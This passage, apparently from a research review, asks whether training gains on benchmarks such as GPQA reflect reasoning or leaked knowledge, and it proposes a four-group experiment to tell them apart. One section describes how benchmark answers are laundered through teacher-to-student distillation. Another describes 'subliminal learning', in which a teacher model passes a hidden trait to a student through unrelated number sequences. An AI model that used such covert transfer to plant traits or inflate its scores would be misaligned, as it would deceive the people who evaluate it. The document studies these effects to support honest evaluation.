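Du and colleagues also found that format had a large effect in a related model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. A strict grader accepted correct answers only in the required format, while a lenient one accepted them in any format. Early training raised the strict score much more than the lenient one. A further 2,000 steps raised the lenient score from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, which they describe as a modest but genuine reasoning gain. Training that elicits existing ability may also teach the model something new, and longer training may do more of both.

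### Training on one set of facts and recalling another

Training can also help a model recall facts it already stores, even when those facts do not appear in the new data. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* with PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and other entities.

Training used questions the model could not answer, about facts so obscure that the subject and answer never appeared together in a large public text collection. The test used facts that appeared often in that collection but that the model failed to recall in three attempts. The training and test facts involved different kinds of relation, so the training facts could not supply the test answers.

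Reinforcement learning raised recall of the test facts from 0 to 10.1 percent in Qwen3-8B-Instruct. Supervised fine-tuning on the same training facts raised it to only 0.96 percent. A model may occasionally recall a fact by luck after three failures, but fine-tuning's low result suggests that luck accounts for little of the 10.1 percent.

Zhang and colleagues think the model learns to search its memory more effectively. To identify medical procedure code 57.95, for example, a reasoning model recalls the chapter, then the range 57.0 to 57.99, and finally the code for replacing a urinary catheter. Telling an ordinary chat model to recall the hierarchy this way improves its accuracy without training. On a test of medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 trailed the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by 23.7 points, and the prompt reduced the gap to 7.5 points.

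Knowledge benchmarks partly measure how well a model remembers subjects such as chemistry or medicine, so better recall is not necessarily a sign of leakage. But training a model to search its memory could also help it recall leaked answers. Zhang and colleagues did not test this, but they found that the model had to keep learning from its own fresh answers. When it trained on a fixed set of its correct answers, recall reached only 2.4 percent. The effect may therefore be smaller for methods such as D-CoT, which train on a fixed set of teacher-written responses.

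### A contaminated teacher

A teacher can pass on benchmark content by writing it into the training data, where a filter has some chance of finding it. An experiment from 2024 showed that benchmark answers can also pass through examples about something else. Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, used small models that were already outdated at the time:

1. They trained a two-layer BERT model, the teacher, directly on the GPQA-Diamond test, where it then scored 95.45 percent.
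2. They gave the teacher questions from MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, and recorded the numerical score it assigned to each answer option.
3. They trained a second two-layer BERT model, the student, on the MedMCQA questions and the teacher's scores.
4. They tested the student on GPQA-Diamond, which it had never seen.

The student scored 73.94 percent, while the same kind of model scored 25.76 percent after ordinary training, about the same as guessing. A two-layer model could not plausibly reason well enough to explain the difference.

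In step 3, the student learned from both the correct MedMCQA answers and the teacher's scores:

loss = (1 − α) × error on the correct answers + α × difference from the teacher's scores

Even at α = 0.1, where the correct answers had nine times the weight, the student reached 48.5 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Presumably, a student that copies the teacher's scores on enough medical questions also comes to resemble the teacher on other questions.

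Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment with RACE, a set of English reading-comprehension questions that has little to do with graduate-level science. The student still reached 69.16 percent.

They also measured how similar the training questions were to GPQA's. Only 47 pairs of MedMCQA and GPQA questions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and only 2 pairs of RACE and GPQA questions did. They suggest that the closer match helps explain why MedMCQA transferred more, but similar questions can't explain most of the leak. If each of the 47 pairs had revealed the answer to a different one of GPQA-Diamond's 198 questions, the score would have risen by at most 24 points, yet it rose by 48. For RACE, the two pairs could explain at most 1 point of a 43-point rise. A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would therefore probably have left most of the leak in place.

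*Data Laundering* shows that benchmark knowledge can leak from a teacher model to a student trained on its output, but it does not show that such leaks are common or large in practice. A developer who trains on another company's model usually sees only the text it produces, which reveals much less about the teacher than its scores for every option would. Teachers also are not normally trained on a benchmark until they can answer nearly every question.

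### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Research on "subliminal learning" shows that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original 2025 experiments by Cloud and colleagues. In one example, they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers sometimes took on the same obsession. The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

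Cloud and colleagues studied teachers and students that came from the same starting model. Their similar weights could let a student pick up patterns in the numbers that an unrelated model would miss. D-CoT's teacher and student belong to the same family but differ in size, so they do not share starting weights.

The 2026 paper's title attributes subliminal learning to LoRA. If that is right, the effect may be much less of a concern when developers train all of a model's weights instead of a small added set. The paper focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

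The experiments with cats and numbers did not test whether information as detailed as benchmark answers can pass through unrelated text. A fondness for cats is one broad tendency that could slightly affect every number the teacher writes, whereas the answers to GPQA-Diamond are 198 separate pieces of information.

### Why a clean starting model is hard to establish

A developer could try to rule out the first route by testing the starting model for contamination. Without access to the model's training data, the developer has to look for signs in its behaviour, such as unusual confidence on test items. In October 2025, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* reported that such methods become unreliable after reinforcement learning, even though the inflated scores remain. Most current reasoning models have undergone reinforcement learning, so finding no signs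 of contamination is weak evidence that the test was absent from their training data.

Asking a model to complete partial questions has a similar limitation. An exact completion is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but a failure proves little, because a model that learned from a paraphrase or translation probably wouldn't reproduce the original wording.

These doubts apply to Qwen3-8B, the starting model for D-CoT. Yan and colleagues found that it completes partial mathematics questions much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B does. This makes it less safe to assume that Qwen3-8B was free of benchmark content before D-CoT training, though it doesn't show that the model had seen GPQA-Diamond or MMLU-Pro, the benchmarks in the D-CoT experiments. Searching the training data of both the starting model and the teacher would be more informative, but developers rarely publish that data.

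## Does reasoning learned in one domain carry over to another?

Training on unrelated domains can only produce a reasoning gain if something learned in one subject helps in another. Most researchers test this by training a model with reinforcement learning on one kind of problem and comparing its scores on another kind before and after. Many scores rise, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the pair of domains and on the starting model. Part of the gain often comes from learning the answer format or from drawing out abilities the model already had.

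### Gains on unrelated problems

In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) introduced more than 100 programs that generate problems and check answers. Because the test problems are new, a model can't have memorised them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of problem at a time and tested it on others. The table gives accuracy in percent, with dashes for combinations they did not report.

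| Test category | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Arithmetic | 29.6 | 46.1 | 45.2 | – | – |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| ARC grid puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Training on algorithms more than doubled the algebra score. Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that skill in following procedures generalises across mathematics.

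Game training raised the algebra score by 21.8 points, but elicitation or format probably explains part of that rise. The model barely learned to play the games, so they are unlikely to have taught it much algebra. In a separate experiment, game training raised accuracy on a held-out game from 0 to only 3.3 percent. Training also gave a small reward for correct formatting, which the model learned first. The scores in the table leave out that reward, but better formatting can still raise them.

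In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a control that helps distinguish reasoning gains from leaked knowledge. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images and text, on two games. In Snake, the model steers a snake towards apples. In Rotation, it judges whether an object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. After training on both games, its average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 percent on three visual mathematics benchmarks and from 44.8 to 57.1 percent on two sets of geometry problems.

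The control was a model trained on Snake with random moves labelled as the best and worst. Its average over mathematics, geometry and questions about 3D scenes was 49.4 percent, compared with 49.1 before training and 62.3 with correct labels. Practice at answering in the right format therefore explains little of the gain. The model needed accurate feedback about the game, but that feedback could have worked by encouraging skills it already had, such as reading an image carefully. Most of the increase with correct labels came from the 3D scenes, where accuracy rose from 54.9 to 82.6 percent, while mathematics rose by only 1.7 points.

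### Scores that start at or below chance

A low starting score makes transfer hard to interpret. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems from each of four domains. The table shows percent accuracy at the start and end of training.

| Training domain | MATH-500 | GPQA | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
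| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Random guessing on GPQA should score about 25 percent, so a model that starts near 10 percent probably often fails to give a valid answer. If it began giving valid answers to 80 percent of the questions, up from 40 percent, its score would double from 10 to 20 percent even if every answer were a guess. After training on mathematics or logic, the model still scored below 25 percent, so its gains are not evidence that it became better at science.

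On MATH-500, training on any of the other three domains added between 18 and 24 points, almost as much as training on mathematics itself. Yang, Wang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of mathematics in pretraining. If so, training on the other domains mainly helped it use what it knew. The scores also depend on how they were measured. Elsewhere in the paper, the model trained only on mathematics scores 82.8 percent instead of 66.3.

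In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) report gains on GPQA for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which initially scored at chance. They used about 100,000 scientific and technical documents to write questions and marking rubrics. The model answered each question without access to the source passage. An LLM judge with access to the passage awarded points for each rubric criterion, and the reward was the share of available points the answer earned.

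| Benchmark | Before | After | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Main | 25.22 | 33.93 | +8.71 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.24 | 32.32 | +8.08 |
| MATH | 50.06 | 52.88 | +2.82 |
| GSM8K | 84.53 | 85.44 | +0.91 |

The gain on GPQA-Diamond is 16 more correct answers out of 198. GPQA Main includes those questions, so the two GPQA results are not independent. The results also come from a single training run. Bhattarai and colleagues consider the results more consistent with better reasoning than with recall, because they did not derive any of the benchmarks from the documents.

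But a corpus can be independent of a benchmark and still cover the same subjects. The rubrics reward correct scientific facts and terminology, so training favours answers that contain them, even though the model never sees the passages. The model could have learned some science this way or become better at recalling what it already knew. Bhattarai and colleagues do not report checking the documents for similarity to GPQA. The experiment shows that training on scientific questions can help with other scientific questions, a weaker result than transfer between unrelated domains.

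### Prompts can create or hide transfer

Each question reaches a model inside a template, the fixed wording that tells it how to respond. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) show how much the template can matter. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the base model and the already fine-tuned Instruct model, on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out who always tells the truth and who always lies.

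Puzzle training raised the base model's score on MATH-500 from 56.4 to 68.4 percent. The Instruct version, which had already learned to follow instructions, scored 69.0 percent before puzzle training and 73.2 percent afterwards. The base model's gain therefore only brought it about level with the Instruct version's starting score. On AIME 2024, the base model's score appears to have risen from 10 to 20 percent, a difference of three problems, but another table in the paper gives the trained model's score as 10 percent.

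ZebraLogic gives a stronger hint of a format effect. The base model scored 0.3 percent before training on programming problems and 31.2 percent after. The Instruct version scored 31.5 percent without that training. It is more likely that the base model had been failing to produce an answer the grader could read than that programming taught it to solve logic grids.

Templates can also make a model appear to have lost skills. After puzzle training, the base model's score on MBPP fell from 64.8 to 51.8 percent with the training template, but the trained model scored 64.4 percent with Qwen's own template. The Instruct version was even more sensitive to the template. After puzzle training, it scored 73.2 percent on MATH-500 with the training template and 1.8 percent with Qwen's.

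Asking for written reasoning can have a similar effect. In *PuzzleCraft*, Jeddi, Karaimer and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reassemble shuffled pieces of photographs. Its average on six visual benchmarks rose from 72.9 to 75.7 percent when the model was prompted to write out its reasoning, but only from 74.9 to 75.2 percent when it was prompted for just an answer. Writing out its reasoning had lowered the untrained model's score, so much of the apparent gain came from recovering that loss.

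### Skills that do not carry over

In the experiments by Yang, Wang and colleagues, logic and puzzle skills depended much more on direct practice. Training on logic raised the logic score to 97.7 percent, while training on other domains never raised it above 33 percent. Only puzzle training raised the puzzle score above 7 percent. The researchers suggest that pretraining included few such problems, so there would have been little logic or puzzle skill for training on other domains to bring out.

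Similar-looking tasks may not share skills either. Jeddi and colleagues trained separate models on three visual puzzles: rearranging tiles (Jigsaw), choosing the missing patch of a photo (PatchFit), and identifying how far a photo has been turned (Rotation).

| Training | Jigsaw | PatchFit | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6 | 21.2 | 53.3 |
| Jigsaw | 36.7 | 21.7 | 33.9 |
| PatchFit | 17.9 | 62.6 | 51.8 |
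| Rotation | 25.6 | 20.9 | 70.8 |

Each model improved clearly only on the puzzle it was trained on, and Jigsaw training lowered the Rotation score by 19.4 points. Yet the Jigsaw model's average over nine outside benchmarks, including mathematics, rose from 64.9 to 67.8 percent. If Jigsaw training had taught visual reasoning in general, we would expect at least some benefit on Rotation, so the rise on outside benchmarks alone is weak evidence of a general skill.

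Training in one domain can also reduce performance in another. Li and colleagues trained their base model on CountDown, a task of combining given numbers to reach a target, and its score on the HumanEval programming benchmark fell from 70.1 to 23.8 percent. The Instruct version's score fell only from 82.9 to 79.9. In *When Domains Interact*, the effect of mathematics training on science performance depended on the order of training. A model trained on science scored 38.3 percent on GPQA, but only 25.4 after further training on mathematics. Training on mathematics first and science second gave 40.8.

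### The same training in two models

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The two models changed in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics.

| Test | Qwen3 before | Qwen3 after | Gemma 3 before | Gemma 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
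| GPQA-Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |

The GPQA-Diamond scores come from three attempts per question. Using 1,024 attempts, Cheng and colleagues measured a rise in average accuracy from 36.7 to 46.0 percent for Qwen3 and almost no change for Gemma 3, from 39.0 to 38.6. The difference between the models is therefore not noise, though the fall in Gemma's score may be.

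Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on mathematics solutions written by a teacher, Qwen3-32B. This is closer to D-CoT's method, which also used teacher-written responses. The Qwen3 student's GPQA-Diamond score rose from 42.4 to 56.1 percent, while Gemma's fell from 38.1 to 32.8 percent. They think the Qwen3 student benefited from its similarity to the teacher. A model's score on a science benchmark can therefore rise by nearly 14 points after fine-tuning on mathematics solutions alone, though this doesn't happen for every model.

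To explain such differences, Cheng and colleagues separate choosing a strategy from carrying it out:

chance of a correct answer = sum over strategies of (chance of choosing the strategy × chance that it succeeds)

Suppose a model solves problems by listing cases 70 percent of the time and by algebra 30 percent of the time. On one task, listing succeeds 20 percent of the time and algebra 80 percent, so the model scores 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 percent. If training makes it choose algebra 90 percent of the time, its score rises to 74 percent, even though it is no better at algebra.

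The same change can lower scores on other tasks. On a task where listing succeeds 80 percent of the time and algebra 10 percent, the score falls from 59 to 17 percent. A change in preference between methods can therefore produce both transfer and forgetting without adding or removing any ability.

Samples from Qwen3 partly fit this account. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. On one programming question, the untrained model used three strategies in 16 attempts, and the trained model used only one of them. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's responses used a strategy that did not appear in the untrained model's 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those strategies may have been new to the model, and others may have been too rare to appear in 16 attempts.

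### When training adds an ability

Researchers can't usually tell whether a strategy is new, because they don't know everything in the pretraining data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic stories. They controlled each story's setting, such as a zoo or a school, and the number of operations needed to solve it. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right.

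Zhang, Neubig and Yue's first set of models was pretrained on problems of 2 to 10 operations. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning made existing ability more reliable, raising accuracy on a single attempt but not the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. Training on problems of 11 to 14 operations raised the share solved in 128 attempts, both at that length and at 15 to 20 operations. They call the 11 to 14 range the edge of competence, where a model often fails but can sometimes succeed. Training on much easier or harder problems brought little or no new ability.

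If the starting model can already do the training tasks, familiar material from an unrelated domain may therefore bring only elicitation.

A second experiment tested how much the model needs to know about a new setting. In pretraining, models saw problems of up to 20 operations in one setting, but only two-operation problems in another. The share of examples from the second setting varied from model to model. All the models then went through reinforcement learning on an equal mix of the two settings.

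Reinforcement learning failed to carry the longer reasoning over to the second setting when that setting made up none or only 0.1 percent of the pretraining examples, even though half the reinforcement-learning problems came from it. When it made up 1 percent, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems there.

The experiment doesn't establish 1 percent as a general threshold. Its models had only 100 million parameters and learned from 10 billion tokens of artificial text, so 1 percent was 100 million tokens. A larger model might need the same share, the same number of tokens, or neither. But the result suggests that reasoning transfers more easily to a subject whose basics the model already knows. Current models have seen plenty of physics and chemistry, so transfer to GPQA is plausible, and it would depend on knowledge from pretraining.

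### Different topics, shared procedures

Even when training does teach something new, the subject of the training data may not reveal what it was. Consider a warehouse that packs two lamps and one battery into each emergency kit. With 10 lamps and 3 batteries, it can pack

min(10 / 2, 3 / 1) = 3 kits.

Two molecules of hydrogen react with one of oxygen to make two of water, so 10 moles of hydrogen and 3 of oxygen can make 2 × min(10 / 2, 3 / 1) = 6 moles of water. A model trained on the warehouse problem could learn to find the ingredient that runs out first and apply the same rule in chemistry. A similarity check would probably give the two problems a low score because their topics and wording differ.

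In *Play to Generalize*, Xie and colleagues describe their training as free of worked solutions, equations and diagrams, but their prompts for Snake included instructions for mathematical thinking. One was to find the nearest apple by Manhattan distance, the number of steps across plus the number of steps up or down. The distance from (2, 3) to (7, 5), for example, is 5 + 2 = 7. The next table shows the effect of removing the instructions from Snake training.

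| Training | Mathematics | Geometry | 3D scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake without the instructions | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake with the instructions | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |

Without the instructions, the gain in mathematics almost disappeared and the gain in geometry fell by about half. The instructions also made responses longer, so the instructions' mathematical content may not explain the whole difference. The pattern of gains still suggests shared procedures, since Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while Rotation helped more with angles and lengths.

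Earlier evidence suggests that models also learn procedures this way in pretraining. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) used influence functions to rank pretraining documents by their effect on a model's answers. When two questions required the same procedure with different numbers, similar documents tended to rank highly for both. Factual questions depended more on specific, infrequent documents. On average, each document influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones.

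These estimates are for two old models and concern pretraining rather than later training on a chosen domain. But if the same holds more widely, a filter for individual near-matches will miss much of what helps with reasoning, because the help is spread across many documents that share a method. Even when low similarity shows that the training data and a benchmark cover different topics, the training may still have taught something relevant.

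### Reasoning or leakage?

Whether using a shared procedure counts as reasoning depends partly on how closely the procedure fits the test. Zhang, Neubig and Yue define contextual generalization as applying the same underlying calculation in a new setting. They would count it as successful generalization if a model learned from a problem about a school and then solved a zoo version with identical steps. Spiesberger and colleagues would call the school problem a semantic duplicate, because learning to solve it is enough to solve the zoo problem. The same success can therefore count as generalization or contamination, depending on the definition.

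There is a good case for counting broad procedures as reasoning, because if every learned method counted as leakage, education could never improve anyone's reasoning. The rule about the scarcest ingredient works in chemistry, cooking and manufacturing, and the solver still has to recognise when to use it. A chemistry question may also require the solver to work out the balanced equation, which the solver can't learn from the warehouse problem.

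The case for counting a gain as general reasoning weakens as the learned procedure becomes narrower. A fixed routine for checking suspects may help with one benchmark's murder mysteries and almost nothing else. A developer could also rewrite every calculation in a chemistry benchmark as a warehouse problem with the same numbers. A similarity filter might pass every item because the topics are unrelated, but a model trained on them would have practised the solutions to the test. That should count as leakage, even if the training data contains no chemistry.

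Cases between these extremes differ in how much of the solution the model had to assemble itself. Zhang, Neubig and Yue compared the structure of correct solutions in the less familiar setting with that of problems from the familiar one. The models mostly reused existing structures on problems of up to 10 operations but produced more new ones on longer problems, especially when pretraining had included enough of the less familiar setting. Combining known steps in a new way is better evidence of reasoning than repeating a whole solution with different nouns, though both can raise a score by the same amount.

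## What experiment would separate reasoning from leaked knowledge?

An experiment needs several comparisons to separate a reasoning gain from the effects of leaked knowledge, elicitation and changes in format, with each comparison testing a different explanation. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a method of organising answers, such as D-CoT's control tags, makes a model reason better on a science benchmark.

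| Part of the experiment | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Related and unrelated training domains, each with and without the method | Benchmark content in the new training data; the effect of any extra training |
| Equal answer lengths in training, several token limits in testing | The model finishes more of its answers |
| A control benchmark | The model has learned a pattern specific to the target benchmark |
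| Altered items | The model remembers the original wording or numbers |
| Questions newer than the models' training data | The starting model or the teacher had seen the test |
| A separate test of the required facts | The model knows or recalls more facts |
| Scores by degree of overlap with the training data | Individual leaked items account for the gain |

### Four training groups

The developer trains four copies of the starting model, two on examples about science and two on examples about unrelated subjects such as warehouses and weddings. In each pair, one copy is trained on answers that use the method and the other on answers to the same requests that don't. The number of examples, the teacher and the length of the answers are the same for all four copies. Ubukata's experiments cover only the untrained model and the copy trained on unrelated subjects with the method.

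The next table uses invented scores, in percent, for a test of 198 questions.

| Pattern | Training domain | Without the method | With the method | Effect of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours reasoning | Unrelated | 50.0 | 56.1 | +6.1 |
| Favours reasoning | Related | 54.0 | 60.1 | +6.1 |
| Favours leakage | Unrelated | 50.0 | 51.0 | +1.0 |
| Favours leakage | Related | 54.0 | 65.2 | +11.1 |

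The difference in differences is the method's effect with related data minus its effect with unrelated data. It is 0 points (6.1 − 6.1) in the pattern that supports reasoning and 10.1 points (11.1 − 1.0) in the pattern that supports leakage.

If the method helps as much with examples about weddings as with examples about science, benchmark content in the new data is an unlikely explanation. If nearly all the benefit depends on science examples, the teacher may have put benchmark material into its structured answers. A method that doesn't help at all would also give a difference in differences of zero, so evidence of reasoning must include a clear gain with unrelated data.

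Both patterns have other possible causes. A sound method might work better with science examples because the model learns from them when to apply each step in science. A leak in the requests would affect both science groups, so it would cancel out of the difference in differences. It would still be part of the 4-point gap between the two groups trained without the method, mixed with any ordinary science the model learned from the examples.

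If benchmark answers leaked into the starting model, the leak is harder to detect, because training on any subject could bring out those stored answers and produce the same pattern of scores as a reasoning gain. A placebo group, such as one trained with random rewards, would show how much elicitation alone can raise the score.

A deliberate leak can show what leakage looks like in the same set-up. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) created 2,048 small database and Python tasks, each with four possible values. A private list determined the correct value, and the task contained no clue to it, so a model without the list could only guess. For each model and type of task, Singh trained one copy on half of the list and another on the other half, then compared the two copies on the same tasks. Exposure to the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points.

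This comparison isolates the effect of leakage well because task difficulty and the amount of training are the same in both conditions. The effect of ordinary leaks may differ in size, since Singh repeated each entry 32 times in each of two formats. The tasks also leave no room for reasoning, so they can't show how leakage and reasoning combine.

### How certain the result would be

A score near 50 percent on 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 198), or 3.6 points. If each of the four groups took a different test of that size, the difference in differences would have a standard error of about 7 points and a 95 percent margin of error of about 14, so even the hypothetical 10.1-point result could be chance.

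Paired comparison helps because all four models answer the same questions, and a hard question tends to be hard for all of them. Comparing the models question by question removes this shared variation. If one model alone solves b questions, the other alone solves c, and there are n in total, the standard error of the difference between their scores is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

In the leakage pattern, suppose b and c are 27 and 5 for the science pair and 17 and 15 for the unrelated pair. The standard errors of the two differences are then 2.7 and 2.9 points. If the two differences vary independently, the difference in differences has a standard error of 4.0 points and a margin of 7.8. Its value of 10.1 points exceeds that margin, so it is distinguishable from zero.

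The reasoning pattern is harder to establish, because a result of 0 ± 7.8 points is consistent with a substantial leak. Reducing the margin of error to ±3 points would take about 1,300 questions if the answers varied in the same way. The developer should decide beforehand how small the difference must be to count as negligible. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such bounds in advance and compares two samples from the same model to check that the procedure finds no difference where none exists.

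Averaging several answers to each question reduces the error further. For the 164 questions of HumanEval, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of about 4 points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points with both pairing and averaging. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) also recommends clustered standard errors, which are needed when a test contains several versions of one question. These methods don't account for variation between training runs, so each group needs several separately trained copies.

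*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16 percent of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Answer length and the control benchmark

Models trained on answers of equal length may write answers of different lengths, so the developer should still test them under several token limits, report how often each model gives no answer, and prompt unfinished responses for an answer. Training on answers of equal length can also hide a real benefit if the method works partly by making the model spend longer checking its answers.

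A control benchmark should test the same ability through a different kind of problem, and the starting model should score well above chance on it. Spiesberger and colleagues used TrueDetective as the control for MuSR, but the starting model scored only 28 percent on it, compared with about 24 percent for guessing.

A gain on both benchmarks is evidence that the improvement didn't come only from narrow practice on one of them. It could still come from better formatting or elicitation, and the control benchmark may have leaked too.

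### Altered items

If a model has memorised a question, changing the question should lower its score. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the new versions. The researchers suggested contamination as one explanation and argued that the models imitated reasoning steps from their training data.

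Later work weakened that conclusion. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a method that accounts for differences between questions. Only 8 changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers, and after allowing for this, the drop was no longer significant in about half of the 8. Phi-2 no longer showed a drop when it wrote code and left the arithmetic to a computer. Długosz and colleagues found just two models whose drop they could explain only by patterns learned in training.

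These models are all small and old, but newer ones also lose accuracy on altered items. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) rewrote the stories in GSM8K while keeping the numbers and answers. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on these versions, and by 7.6 points when they rewrote the *GSM-Symbolic* questions in the same way.

Part of the drop may come from how they selected the questions. They tried the new versions on three other models and discarded many that all three solved, which favours harder versions. Keeping the same answers also makes this a weak test for leakage, because a model that had memorised an answer could still use it.

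*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), which starts from the same 100 questions, found that stronger models are largely robust to rewording and format changes. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of olympiad-level problems whose altered versions lower the accuracy of frontier models. Because these examples were selected, they don't show how often such failures happen.

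Rewording has similar problems outside mathematics. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions. Average accuracy was 61.5 percent on the originals, 56.4 percent on paraphrases, and 54.5 percent on versions that described key people or things instead of naming them. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret the drops as reliance on familiar wording.

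But the descriptive versions may simply be harder, because the model also has to work out who or what each description refers to. GPT-4o wrote all the variants, and its accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases, so the wording may have suited it better than it suited the other models. The paper's results are also inconsistent. The drop from the originals to the descriptive versions is 7.0 points in the table by model and 11.5 in the table by subject, although both tables cover the same six models and six subjects.

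A model known not to have seen the test can show how much harder the new wording is. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, use another difference in differences:

corrected effect = (original − reworded score of the tested model) − (original − reworded score of a clean model)

On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording than on a reworded version. A model with a 25-point gap would have a corrected effect of about 4 points.

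Xiao and Cheng tested the measure on Llama 2 models that earlier researchers had deliberately contaminated. The average corrected effect was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set and −1.2 points for models trained only on the benchmark's training set. The measure missed models trained on the reworded test, which did better on the reworded questions. Newly written equivalent questions exposed that leak, with a gap of 33.4 points.

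In the four-group experiment, the unrelated group without the method can serve as the reference. If the method widens the accuracy gap between original and altered items, it may be bringing out memorised answers. A steady gap doesn't rule out leakage, because leaked information can also raise accuracy on altered items. In Singh's experiment, it still raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.3 points after paraphrasing and 2.8 to 5.6 points after changes to the task's structure.

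### Questions newer than the training data

A model cannot have memorised a question that did not exist when developers collected its training data. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) therefore split benchmark items by whether they came from before or after the data cutoffs of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Comparing different models by training cutoff is less reliable, because newer models are usually more capable as well as more exposed. Xiao and Cheng examined one set of 12 models and found that none was old enough to be clean for 9 of 11 benchmarks. In a larger set, the estimated effect of exposure on GSM8K was positive or negative depending on how they weighted the questions.

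The four-group experiment avoids this problem because all the copies start from the same model. If the method adds 6 points on both old and new questions, stored answers are unlikely to explain the gain. If it adds 6 points on old questions and none on new ones, leakage is likely, provided the two sets are about equally difficult.

The new questions must also be newer than the teacher's training data, since a teacher with a later cutoff could have seen them and passed them on to the student. Outsiders usually have to take the developer's word for both models' cutoff dates. New questions can also still follow templates that the student has seen before.

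### Testing the facts separately

A higher score on a science test may mean the model recalls more science. The developer can list the facts each question needs and test the model on those facts before and after training. If recall stays the same while the score rises, better recall is an unlikely cause.

In *VisualPuzzles*, Song, Ou and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write such checklists for 50 of their picture puzzles and 50 questions from MMMU, a university-level benchmark. On average, the MMMU questions needed 3.9 items of knowledge and the puzzles needed 1.1. Many models scored above 90 percent on the checklist questions for the puzzles, but most scored below 60 percent on those for MMMU. Across models, checklist scores correlated with benchmark scores at 0.8 on MMMU and 0.4 on the puzzles.

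Small improvements in recall can matter a lot when a question needs several facts. If a model recalls each of four facts independently with probability 0.6, it recalls all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). Raising the probability for each fact to 0.7 nearly doubles this, to 24 percent.

One answer per fact would be a noisy measure of whether a model knows it. *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) asks about each fact ten times and counts it as known if no wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

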